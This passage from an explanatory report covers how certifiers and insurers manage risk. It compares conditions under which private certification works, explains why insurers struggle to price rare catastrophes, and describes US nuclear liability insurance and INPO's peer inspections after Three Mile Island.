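The same competition can encourage precautions that the client pays for. A station owner who buys a double-walled tank can get a lower premium from any insurer that recognises the lower risk, so an insurer that ignores the new tank will lose his business. Although poaching weakens an insurer's reason to do research and give advice, it strengthens the owner's reason to buy safer equipment. This may partly explain why Ben-Shahar and Logue disagree with the sceptics. Their view fits the fuel tanks well, since insurers already knew what made tanks leak and only had to set premiums to match, while the sceptics' view fits dangers that nobody yet understands, where somebody first has to pay for the research.

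### Losses, tests and the cost of being wrong

The certifiers and insurers that worked shared several features, though none had all of them. Most could learn from frequent losses with identifiable causes. Fuel-tank insurers, for example, could use thousands of leaks to work out how much to charge for insuring an old steel tank. By contrast, defaults on triple-A securities were so rare before the crash that a rating could be wrong for years without anyone noticing. A certifier needs frequent evidence of its own mistakes, but this can come from inspections as well as losses. Boiler inspectors learned more from cracks than from explosions, and kosher certification worked even though nobody falls ill from eating food with a false kosher label.

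Tests have to predict the losses that matter. The best evidence that a test did so is for side-impact crash ratings, which matched deaths on real roads. The peanut audit gave high marks to a company whose products went on to poison people. Still, a test can be useful before anyone has proved that it works. Lytton cites Ross Cheit's study of private safety standards, which found that they often rested on educated guesses but were mostly reasonable, and were more often too strict than too lax. Kosher certification doesn't depend on such predictions, because food is kosher if it was made according to the rules, and an inspector who checks that the rules were followed is checking what the customer wants.

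A certifier is likely to be more careful if it, or whoever funds it, loses money when it is wrong. Mill owners who insured one another paid for every fire their inspectors failed to prevent. The rating agencies collected their fees long before the securities failed. Standard & Poor's and Moody's paid more than $2 billion between them to settle government claims, but not until 2015 and 2017. However, a financial stake does little good if the inspector cannot detect the danger. The boiler insurer in the Brockton disaster had money at stake and still missed the crack, because nobody knew how to find it. Reputation can replace a direct financial stake if enough people are checking the certifier's work. The Orthodox Union pays no claims, and its main financial reason for care is the risk of losing its reputation with strict customers.

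### Payment, cooperation and demand

Certifiers can fund their testing more easily if, like UL, they can withhold the benefit from those who do not pay. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Lytton says that fees give UL a reason to inspect factories at least four times a year, far more often than most government programmes do. But car insurers fund crash ratings that anybody can use, and the factory mutuals gave much of their research away, so a group that gains enough from the work may pay for it even if others use it for free. Charging for access can also create the conflict of interest found in issuer-pays models, because the easiest customer to exclude is often the firm that wants the certificate.

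The law has to let competing insurers and certifiers cooperate where their work requires it. Fire insurers needed joint loss records to price bad wiring, and kosher agencies have a trade association that agrees on standards and warns members about lax certifiers. Cooperation can also hurt competitors, as it did the makers of plastic conduit and time-delay boiler cutoffs. Risk-based pricing does not always require joint action, since fuel-tank insurers could each set their own prices. Cooperation matters more for research and common standards.

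Certification also needs somebody to ask for it. Electrical inspectors and insurers asked for UL's certification, and the law created demand for fuel-tank insurance. In states with a subsidised fund, hardly any tank owners bought private cover, because the fund was cheaper. But officials can do harm if they demand a certificate without checking its quality. For example, a bank that needs a triple-A rating to satisfy its regulator has little reason to prefer the strictest agency.

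Finally, the people who write the standards have to learn as quickly as the product changes. UL's 1903 standard for fire doors lasted more than a century, and steel tanks rust in much the same way from one decade to the next. But mortgage lending changed so much before 2008 that old default records came from a different kind of loan. Rapid change is also an argument for private standards, since Lytton reports that private bodies routinely revise theirs while government agencies seldom do. Kosher certifiers kept up with industrial food by training specialists and maintaining databases of hundreds of thousands of ingredients.

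The table applies these seven conditions to nine cases. The entries are judgements, and some "partly" entries could reasonably be yes or no. The two failures had paying customers, a certificate they could withhold and no legal obstacle, so those three conditions cannot be enough. Both failures lacked a reliable test and a judge who would suffer a large or prompt loss from being wrong.

| Case | Frequent, traceable losses | Tests predict losses | Judge or backer loses when wrong | Non-payers shut out | Law allows any joint action needed | Someone demands it | Standards keep up |
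|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL and electrical goods | Partly | Probably | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factory mutuals | Yes | Probably | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boiler insurance | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Crash ratings | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kosher food | No | Rules are the goal | Through reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
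| Fuel-tank insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None needed | By law | Yes |
| Texas well bonds | Partly | Partly | Up to the bond | Yes | None needed | By law | Yes |
| Mortgage ratings | No | No | Little and late | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peanut audit | Partly | No | Very little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

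## Why insurers struggle to price rare catastrophes

Insurers of cars and fuel tanks can estimate risk from thousands of claims, but nobody has a comparable record of accidents that happen once in a thousand years and cost billions. An insurer covering such an event must also have the money ready, because the accident could happen in the policy's first year. Both problems make cover expensive and weaken the link between its price and how careful the customer is.

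### What goes into the premium

A premium has to cover the expected loss, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost. If a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. An insurer charging only that much would need a thousand years to collect enough for one accident, so investors have to put up capital in advance. Suppose the insurer keeps the full $10 billion in safe bonds, and its investors want 8 percent a year on top of the interest because they could lose everything. That adds $800 million a year, which brings the premium to $810 million, or 81 times the expected loss, before expenses.

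Suppose the plant's owner installs a second cooling system that halves the chance of an accident. The expected loss falls to $5 million, but the insurer still needs $10 billion in case the accident happens. The premium falls from $810 million to $805 million, about 0.6 percent. This discount correctly matches the reduction in expected damage, but it is easily lost among other changes in the price. If investors asked for a return of 8.1 percent instead of 8 percent, the premium would rise by $10 million, twice what the owner had saved.

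An owner would lower the premium far more by limiting the damage from an accident than by making one less likely. Moving the plant away from a city might cut the cost of the worst accident to $5 billion, even if the accident remained just as likely. The insurer would then need half as much capital, and the premium would fall by $405 million.

Insurers can lower the capital charge by using the same money to back many policies. Kousky (2018) explains that insurers aim to keep their chance of insolvency below a set level, which is 0.5 percent a year under European Union rules. If an insurer covers 100 such plants and their accidents are unrelated, the chance of two or more accidents in the same year is about 0.46 percent, so the insurer can meet the European limit with roughly $10 billion for all of them.

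| Unrelated plants sharing $10 billion of capital | Capital charge per plant | Premium per plant | Saving if one plant halves its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 million | $810 million | 0.6% |
| 20 | $40 million | $50 million | 10% |
| 100 | $8 million | $18 million | 28% |

An insurer whose only policy covers a 1-in-1,000 accident could hold no capital and still comply with a solvency limit, because the rules allow a 1-in-200 chance of failure. If the accident happened, the insurer would be unable to pay its customer's claim.

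Few industries have 100 plants that could each do $10 billion of damage, but reinsurers, which insure other insurers, can combine different dangers, such as Japanese earthquakes and Florida hurricanes. In theory, the capital to cover these risks should also be cheap. In *Commentary*, a 2006 response to a paper on catastrophe insurance, Jaffee points out that losses from most catastrophes are largely unrelated to returns on the rest of an investor's portfolio, so someone with small stakes in many insurers should ask for little extra return.

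In 2005 the president of Allstate, a large American insurer, said that the federal government should be responsible for rare and very costly events. Jaffee suspects that managers who take this view are partly protecting themselves, since a manager who bankrupts the company loses their job and reputation even if its shareholders have spread their investments widely. He notes that Warren Buffett's companies and Lloyd's of London, which lack the usual division between managers and owners, do insure catastrophes.

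In *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, Jaffee and Russell argue that private catastrophe insurance fails mainly because insurers have difficulty arranging capital. In the version published in the *Journal of Risk and Insurance*, they attribute insurers' reluctance to hold enough liquid capital to accounting rules, taxes and the risk of a takeover. For example, American insurers pay tax on money they set aside for a major earthquake, and a company with billions in liquid assets is an attractive takeover target.

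### What a policy limit does to incentives

Insurers seldom cover the whole cost of such an accident. Suppose the plant's policy pays at most $500 million, and the owner has another $2 billion to lose. Halving the risk still prevents an expected $5 million of damage a year, but it saves the insurer only $0.25 million and the owner $1 million. The other $3.75 million benefits victims whom neither would have compensated, or taxpayers who would have helped them.

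If the second cooling system costs $2 million a year, it is well worth having, but the insurer and the owner will not buy it because together they save only $1.25 million.

A higher limit gives the insurer more reason to prevent accidents, but it can also make the owner less careful. Trout says that moral hazard grows with the amount of cover, but this applies only to cover for losses the owner could have paid himself. In the example, the owner can pay for damage between $500 million and $2.5 billion, so insuring that part removes his own reason to prevent it. Cover for damage above $2.5 billion does not weaken his incentives, because he could never have paid for that damage. However, each extra $1 billion of cover is expensive, adding as much as $80 million a year in capital costs.

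Insurers may spend more on inspections to prevent a large loss than the expected savings justify. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention. A claim that size can ruin an insurer's results for the year, and a larger one can put it out of business. Even so, managers are concerned only with losses up to the policy limit.

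### How little a quiet year proves

All these calculations assume that the insurer knows the chance of an accident, which takes a very long time to learn from experience alone.

If the yearly chance of an accident is p, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. This is the 95 percent upper bound, the highest yearly chance that n accident-free years leave reasonably plausible. After 30 accident-free years, the bound is about 1 in 10. The insurer would need about 3,000 such years to bring it down to 1 in 1,000. A hundred plants could accumulate that many in 30 years, but the insurer could pool their records this way only if the plants were much alike and their accidents were unrelated.

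Even a long record without accidents hardly distinguishes a safe plant from a dangerous one. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year has a 97 percent chance of getting through 30 years without one, and a plant with a 1 in 100 chance each year still has a 74 percent chance. An insurer that charges a tenth of the expected loss will therefore probably look prudent for 30 years.

An insurer that initially thinks the two rates equally likely expects to lose $55 million a year on a $10 billion policy. After thirty years without an accident, it should lower its estimate only to $49 million. If an accident happens the following year, it should raise the estimate to about $90 million. Kousky, in *Revised Risk Assessments and the Insurance Industry*, finds that insurers are more likely to revise their view of a risk when they do not know how its losses are distributed or when that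 distribution is changing. When an extreme event changes their view, they reconsider what they charge, how much cover they sell and how much capital they hold. Cover may therefore be scarce and expensive just after an accident has made customers want it.

Insurers take even longer to learn when the harm is slow to appear. Trout gives the example of asbestos, where workers' exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to lawsuits decades later. By then the careless company may have closed. An underwriter, the employee who decides whether to offer a policy and at what price, can also sell cheap cover today and leave the claims to a successor.

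### Losses that strike together

Pooling works because bad luck at one customer usually coincides with ordinary luck at the rest. If losses are correlated, so that many customers tend to suffer them at once, selling more policies helps much less. Suppose an insurer has n similar policies, the yearly loss on each has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it swings around its average), and any two losses have correlation ρ. The variance of the average loss per policy is:

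σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

If losses on different policies are uncorrelated, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches zero as the insurer adds policies. If each pair of losses has a positive correlation ρ, the variance never falls below ρσ², where σ² is the variance of the loss on a single policy. With a correlation of only 0.01, the average loss on a million policies varies about as much as the average loss on 100 unrelated ones. Jaffee reports that the capital an insurer needs per policy also approaches zero if the risks are unrelated, but not if they are correlated.

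In the extreme case, all 100 plants share a hidden design fault that makes them fail in the same year. The insurer would then owe $1 trillion, and holding $10 billion would let it pay only one cent of each dollar claimed. To pay in full, it would have to hold $10 billion for every plant, and the premium would return to $810 million. Pandemics pose the same problem because they harm many policyholders at once.

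Insurers can miss the risk of simultaneous severe losses if they measure correlation only in ordinary years. Resources' *Are Catastrophes Insurable?* describes how severe losses tend to coincide even when they have different causes, as when an earthquake starts fires. An insurer that studied only ordinary house fires and minor tremors might conclude that the two were largely unrelated.

When a single loss is large enough, diversifying can raise an insurer's risk of ruin. Suppose each plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that causes $10 billion in damage, and an insurer fails if it has to pay more than $3 billion. If it insures one plant in full, it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each year. If it insures half of two plants instead, either accident would cost it $5 billion, so its chance of failing nearly doubles. Insuring a quarter of four plants would let it survive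 any single accident, but only because the damage cannot exceed $10 billion. Jaffee warns that where losses can be much larger than expected, this effect may persist across many policies, which would help explain why insurers often prefer not to cover catastrophes at all.

### When experts disagree about the odds

Insurers also charge more when they are unsure how likely a loss is. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, report surveys of three groups in the industry. They asked underwriters to price several hypothetical risks, leaving out expenses and profit. Each risk had a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. In some versions, experts disagreed widely about the probability. In others, the loss could be anywhere from nothing to $2 million, with $1 million as the best estimate. The table gives the average premiums,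 rounded to the nearest $100.

| Risk | Both known | Probability disputed | Size of loss uncertain | Both in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed danger | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leaking underground tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

For the underground tank, doubt about both the odds and the damage nearly doubled the premium, although the expected loss had not changed.

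Actuaries, who calculate premiums from data, raised their prices even more for an unknown probability when losses were correlated. Kunreuther and colleagues describe a warranty on 100,000 computer parts, each with a 1 percent chance of needing a $100 repair, so the expected cost was $1 a part. If the parts failed independently, the typical actuary charged $1.05 a part when the probability was known and $2 when it was not. If the parts would all fail together, those prices were $1.22 and $11.11.

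Insurers have good reason to charge more when they are unsure of the odds, even if failures are independent. If the true failure rate is 2 percent, the insurer has undercharged for every part, and selling more warranties increases its expected loss. An error in the estimate affects every policy based on it, much as a shared design fault would. *Ambiguity and insurance*, a theoretical working paper, reaches a similar conclusion. It models an insurer that wants to survive under a range of estimates of its chance of ruin, and finds general conditions under which a more ambiguous set of policies needs at least as much capital as a less ambiguous one.

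Part of the extra charge may come from adding the same adjustment more than once. One actuary in the survey multiplied the expected loss by 1.25 for a "conf factor" (presumably "confidence"). If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each added 25 percent without knowing the others had, the price would rise by 95 percent. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that companies make their staff disclose such adjustments to one another.

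The surveys are limited evidence because the questions were hypothetical, only 19 percent of the underwriters' questionnaires came back, and between 14 and 22 actuaries answered each version of the warranty question. But real insurers behaved similarly. In the early 1990s few would cover underground fuel tanks, and a consultant had told Congress that the industry did not know what to expect from them. Insurers later found the tanks easier to price because leaks were common and owners could have the tanks tested.

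### Fat tails

The expected cost of the very worst accidents depends on how quickly accidents become less likely as they become larger. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing more than $1 billion of damage, a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing more than $10 billion, a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing more than $100 billion, and so on. Accidents costing between $1 billion and $10 billion then add about $23 million a year to the expected loss. Each larger tenfold range adds the same amount, so the expected loss is infinite unless something limits the damage.

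Catastrophe risks can have fat tails. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) applies the term to any risk whose extreme outcomes become less likely more slowly than an exponential curve would fall. He argues that ignorance alone can create fat tails. People have only a limited record from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary. If they allow for the chance that the true variation is larger than it looks, they must give extreme outcomes more weight, and the resulting forecast can have a fat tail even if the underlying risk does not.

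Weitzman combines this with the common economic assumption that each further loss hurts more as people approach destitution. Then the expected value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite, so society would give up almost anything to guard against the worst outcome. This result holds no matter how much experience people accumulate. He avoids the infinity by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation or the natural world, but the answer then depends heavily on that value.

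Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that a fat tail alone does not produce the result, which also needs special assumptions. In the plant example, if each tenfold increase in damage were 20 times less likely instead of 10 times, each range would add half as much as the one before and the total would be finite. The harm must also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus points out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit the Earth. Real societies accept tiny chances of disaster when preventing them would be ruinous.

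Nordhaus agrees that extreme events can matter a great deal, and according to Dethier, he and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a decision. The dispute matters less to an insurer, because a policy limit keeps its expected payment finite however fat the tail of the loss distribution. But the premium doesn't reflect losses above that limit, so it gives the owner no reason to prevent the accidents that worried Weitzman.

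### Dangers that nobody has listed

Trout reports that when insurers have few claims to study, they sometimes model the causes of loss, such as the physics of hurricanes. This lets them estimate how likely an accident is without waiting for one to happen. Suppose a plant's cooling pump fails once every ten years on average and its backup fails to start once in every hundred attempts. Engineers can test both parts often enough to measure these rates. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can estimate that the plant will lose its cooling about once in 1,000 years.

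The estimate covers only the failures that the engineers thought of. If a flood that happens once in 200 years would disable both pumps, the true chance is about 6 in 1,000. If the engineers have listed the flood but are unsure how often it happens, the insurer can raise the premium or require the owner to move the backup to higher ground. If nobody has thought of the flood, the insurer charges a sixth of what it should for the expected loss. The actuary's 25 percent margin would cover little of the difference.

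Trout concludes that insurers price known but poorly measured dangers fairly well, but are unprepared for dangers they have not identified, such as the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. He adds that no other institution seems to do better. Simply noticing a danger can help a great deal. In the 1990s people worried that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, so insurers excluded such losses and pressed their customers to fix the software.

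Reinsurers interviewed by Kunreuther and colleagues would probably still offer cover, perhaps at a higher price, if experts disagreed about the probability or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact or could not tell how good their information was. In those cases, the customer might know something the reinsurer did not.

Jaffee doubts that a lack of past losses is a basic obstacle to insurance, and points out that insurers covered telecommunications satellites from the first launch. But a satellite is easier to insure than a dangerous plant in that the insurer knows the most it could have to pay. Kunreuther and colleagues class satellites among risks with a disputed probability but a known loss. The insurer can charge too much at first and lower the price as launches succeed.

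Charging a margin for ignorance can encourage safety research, because the customer pays less once the insurer understands the risk better. In the underwriters' survey, resolving the uncertainty about the tank would have cut the premium from $32,300 to $17,500 without making the tank safer. An owner who expected that discount would have good reason to pay for an inspection. The margin can also drive customers away. Jaffee notes that people often think a catastrophe is less likely than their insurer does, and that fewer than 14 percent of eligible California homeowners were buying cover from the state's earthquake insurer in 2006. A judgment-proof company has even less reason to buy cover voluntarily.

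Insurers cannot calculate a margin for a danger that nobody has imagined, so they protect themselves through the terms of the policy. A policy limit caps what they pay whatever the cause, while an exclusion protects them only against losses named in advance. Insurers can also agree to pay only for causes listed in the policy, which leaves the victims of an unforeseen accident without cover.

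## Nuclear power: shared liability and inspection by peers

In the mid-1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. Electricity companies held back because one accident could cost more than everything they owned, and insurers had no record of reactor accidents on which to base a price. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover. By forming a pool, in which each company took a share of every policy, they were able to offer $60 million per plant. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that the worst accident at a large plant could do $7 billion of damage to property, more than a hundred times what the pool would cover.

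Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. It required the owners of large reactors to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell on reasonable terms. The government promised $500 million on top of the insurers' $60 million, and the Act capped liability for an accident at the total, $560 million.

The owner's policy also covers anyone else who helped cause the accident, such as the maker of a faulty valve, except the federal government. Insurers wanted this because they might otherwise have had to pay for the same accident under dozens of suppliers' policies. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a plant cannot claim on its house insurance. In return, the victims of a severe accident need only show that radioactive material from the plant harmed them, not that anyone was at fault.

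### A bill for every reactor

In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's promise with retrospective premiums, which insured firms owe only after an accident, even one at another firm. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, the pool's cover had risen to $160 million and reactor owners had promised about $5 million per reactor. The two sums came to $560 million, and the federal promise lapsed for large reactors. Congress later made the owners' share much bigger.

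The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, updated in 2025, gives the present amounts. Each site carries $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of 95 reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These are the 94 operating reactors and one closed unit at San Onofre in California that still takes part. If this still looks insufficient, each owner can owe up to 5 percent more, about $7.9 million per reactor. The insurance and the owners' payments together come to about $16.3 billion. The Act now runs until 31 December 2065.

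The table applies these limits to accidents of different sizes. The first row is the amount insurers paid after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and the last is roughly the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

| Damage | Insurers pay | All owners pay | Owner of one reactor pays | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $16 million | 0 |
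| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $100 million | 0 |
| $200 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $166 million | $184 billion |

A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe more than $3 billion for an accident at a plant it had no connection to. Its payments would be spread over several years, because the amount due each year is capped. In 2020 the annual cap was about $20.5 million per reactor, so collecting that year's maximum of $137.6 million per reactor would have taken nearly seven years.

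Retrospective premiums give an owner good reason to care how other plants are run, but very little extra reason to run its own safely. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of an accident big enough to cost every owner $158 million per reactor. The owner of one reactor then expects to pay about $1.5 million a year, of which only $15,800 is for accidents at its own plant. Halving the risk at its own plant would save it $7,900 a year and save the other owners about $743,000.

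Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) makes this objection, arguing that pooling gives operators no reason to consider the risks specific to their own plant or location. This is nearly right about the owners' shared payments, but it applies less well to the first $500 million of coverage, for which each site pays its own premium.

### How insurers rate a plant

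The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), had 23 member companies in 2019. It is the only seller of this cover.

Accidents are too rare for ANI to calculate premiums from claims. Its underwriters instead look at the reactor's type, size and location, its containment building, and its operating history. Size and location usually make the biggest difference, so the premium is higher for a large reactor near a city than for a small one in the countryside. The underwriters also compare each plant's operating record with those of all the others, and add a charge or give a credit based on the result.

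According to Trout, ANI's inspectors visit the plants to determine an "Engineering Rating Factor", which can add a surcharge to the base premium. John Gudgel found that the factor tends to agree with the NRC's reports and with a safety index compiled by the plants' own inspection body. ANI's inspectors therefore seem to notice real differences between plants, or at least the same differences that the other two bodies notice. The agreement does not show that any plant improved because of a surcharge.

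The sums are probably too small to have much effect. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power for $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so a year's liability insurance costs little more than one day's revenue. A 20 percent surcharge would add about five and a half hours' revenue.

Owners also get much of the premium back. ANI puts about three-quarters of it in a reserve for ten years and then returns whatever is not needed for claims. In 2018 it refunded just over $53 million, or 92 percent of the reserve from 2008. But the refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so again an owner gains little from its own good record.

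Trout considers nuclear insurance a success at pricing a rare catastrophe. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The Rasmussen Report, the government's main study of the question at the time, had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 NRC study found that actual accidents and near misses fitted the insurers' figure better. But premiums also cover capital and expenses, so the inference is unreliable, and insurers may have expected core damage less often than the 1981 study concluded.

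The insurers have stayed cautious about how much they will pay. The original $60 million would be about $546 million in 2019 money, more than the $500 million they offer now. But they have grown more confident in other respects. ANI's members kept 31 percent of the liability risk in 1998 and passed the rest to reinsurers, but by 2019 they were keeping 66 percent.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its reactors. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the replacement water, and part of the core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, when a similar valve stuck, but a warning about it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

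Management was part of the problem, along with poor communication. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* explains that many executives had regarded nuclear plants as no different from coal or oil plants. They paid attention to output and left the difficult daily work of running the plant to others in the company.

The insurance worked well. The pool had money ready for evacuated families by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and parents of young children to leave. Adjusters asked people to return any money they did not spend, and people returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In total, they paid about $71 million, including $29 million for expenses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the accident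 had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost some $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. The NRC worried that another owner might be unable to afford such a cleanup, and began requiring owners to insure their own sites as well. The minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion.

The accident also hurt uninvolved companies, because it frightened the public and brought nuclear construction almost to a halt. An owner has reason to fear a shutdown at least as much as a retrospective premium. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that stands idle for 24 weeks loses about $160 million in sales. After Fukushima, every reactor in Japan eventually shut down, and most stayed shut for years. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of how American nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island, takes its title from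 the companies' exposure to one another's accidents.

### Inspectors from other plants

The electricity companies responded within the year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* gives its initial budget as $11 million a year, about 1 percent of what the clean-up at Three Mile Island would cost. Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to INPO.

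About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff on loan from other plants spends a couple of weeks at each plant. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, looks for weaknesses and compares the plant with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and reports to the company's chief executive. It also collects accounts of mishaps and sends the lessons to all its members, which nobody had done properly before Three Mile Island.

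INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare. Executives who once left the reactor to their engineers now have to explain bad grades to people they have known for years. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), written after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, attributes INPO's influence to its harsh but private reviews and to the involvement of these executives. Michael Morris, chairman of the electricity company American Electric Power, told the journal there was "no question" that their involvement was the key.

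The companies could share advice freely because in 1980 most of them had a monopoly in their own area. A utility in Ohio lost nothing if one in Georgia ran its reactor better. Many plants now sell power in competitive markets, so their owners may benefit from keeping a good maintenance method to themselves, though an accident at a competitor's plant would still be a disaster for everybody.

The plant owners also have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), now the only company selling the property cover that the NRC requires. NEIL expects its policyholders to belong to INPO and takes INPO's assessments into account when setting premiums. An owner that stopped paying for INPO would therefore risk losing the insurance it needs to keep its licence. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a bad grade adds to an owner's premium, because neither the grades nor the individual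 premiums are public.

NEIL has more reason than ANI to worry about a badly run plant, because it would pay for much of the clean-up and also sells cover against lost output. If its funds run short, it can call on its members for more money, as the old mill owners' mutuals could. It has also carried some of the liability risk. In 2019 it reinsured about 27 percent of ANI's cover, or some $122 million on a full policy. ANI reinsures some of NEIL's property cover.

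### Peach Bottom and the secret grades

In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had changed little. Early in 1988 INPO's president told the company that its running of the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's chairman and president left soon afterwards. INPO evidently helped to force this change in leadership, but only after the NRC had closed the plant.

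Critics of the NRC thought it relied far too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

Critics thought secrecy made this worse. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC to release reports that INPO had given it in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such material public.

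The case for secrecy is that people are franker in private. A manager who expects to read an inspector's criticism in the local newspaper has good reason to hide things from the inspector. But secrecy prevents people who live near a plant from finding out its grade, and they could not tell if INPO became lenient.

The other owners can tell when a plant is careless, and they have money at stake, unlike the auditors who praised the Peanut Corporation of America. This helps protect against one careless plant, but it works less well against a weakness that all the plants share. If every reactor needed a costly new flood wall, all of INPO's members would have to pay for one, and they might all prefer to believe that the old walls were high enough. An outside regulator would not have that motive, though it may give in to pressure from the owners.

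### Who made reactors more reliable?

American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal. A typical reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. These figures measure reliability more than safety, but an automatic shutdown usually means something has gone wrong, and each shutdown depends on safety equipment working.

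There is necessarily less evidence on the worst accidents. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, a span of roughly 4,500 reactor-years. That record suggests that the yearly risk per reactor is below about 1 in 1,500, but it is too short to confirm the much lower figures that engineers calculate. POGO quotes a critic who said the NRC had put the chance of another severe accident at about 50-50 over twenty years, which would be about 29 percent over ten. By 2021 Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage over ten years at 5 percent. The two estimates may use different definitions of an accident, and both depend on what engineers thought to include.

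Rees credits much of the improvement to self-regulation and finds its success surprising. Maria Korsnick, who led the industry's trade association, credited both the plants' safety culture and "a strong, independent regulator", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Nuclear industry push for reduced oversight gaining traction*.

The NRC probably deserves some of the credit. After Three Mile Island it required better training, clearer control rooms and new emergency plans. Its power to close a plant also gave utilities a reason to follow INPO's advice, as the Philadelphia Electric case showed. If POGO was right that the NRC did too little, INPO deserves more of the credit, but their effects are hard to separate because they worked on the same plants in the same years.

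Owners also had a strong commercial motive. Running a 1,000-megawatt reactor 90 percent of the time instead of 60 percent brings in an extra $105 million a year at $40 per megawatt-hour. Some of the improvement in the averages may come from closures. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020, and companies were presumably more willing to close those that ran badly.

Insurance probably affected safety more through its conditions than through its prices. Liability premiums are tiny compared with the value of the electricity, but owners cannot do without NEIL's property cover. Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (2023) describes nuclear insurance as a partnership between the government, private insurers and power companies. His earlier dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security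 and Safety* (2022), also covers pollution and health-care computer systems and concludes that insurance "can improve" safety at firms using new technologies. The nuclear record supports this modest claim. Researchers cannot test how much INPO's grades mattered without seeing them.

All these inspectors can miss the same thing. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the hot, pressurised water. The NRC had let the owner put off an inspection that would have found the damage sooner. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had been trying to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

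The balance between INPO and the NRC may soon change. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) describes courts, Congress and the president all rewriting the rules for licensing reactors at once, to get new designs built faster. If the NRC becomes weaker, INPO's members may lose influence over one another, depending on how much of that influence relied on the NRC.

### Which operators can still free ride

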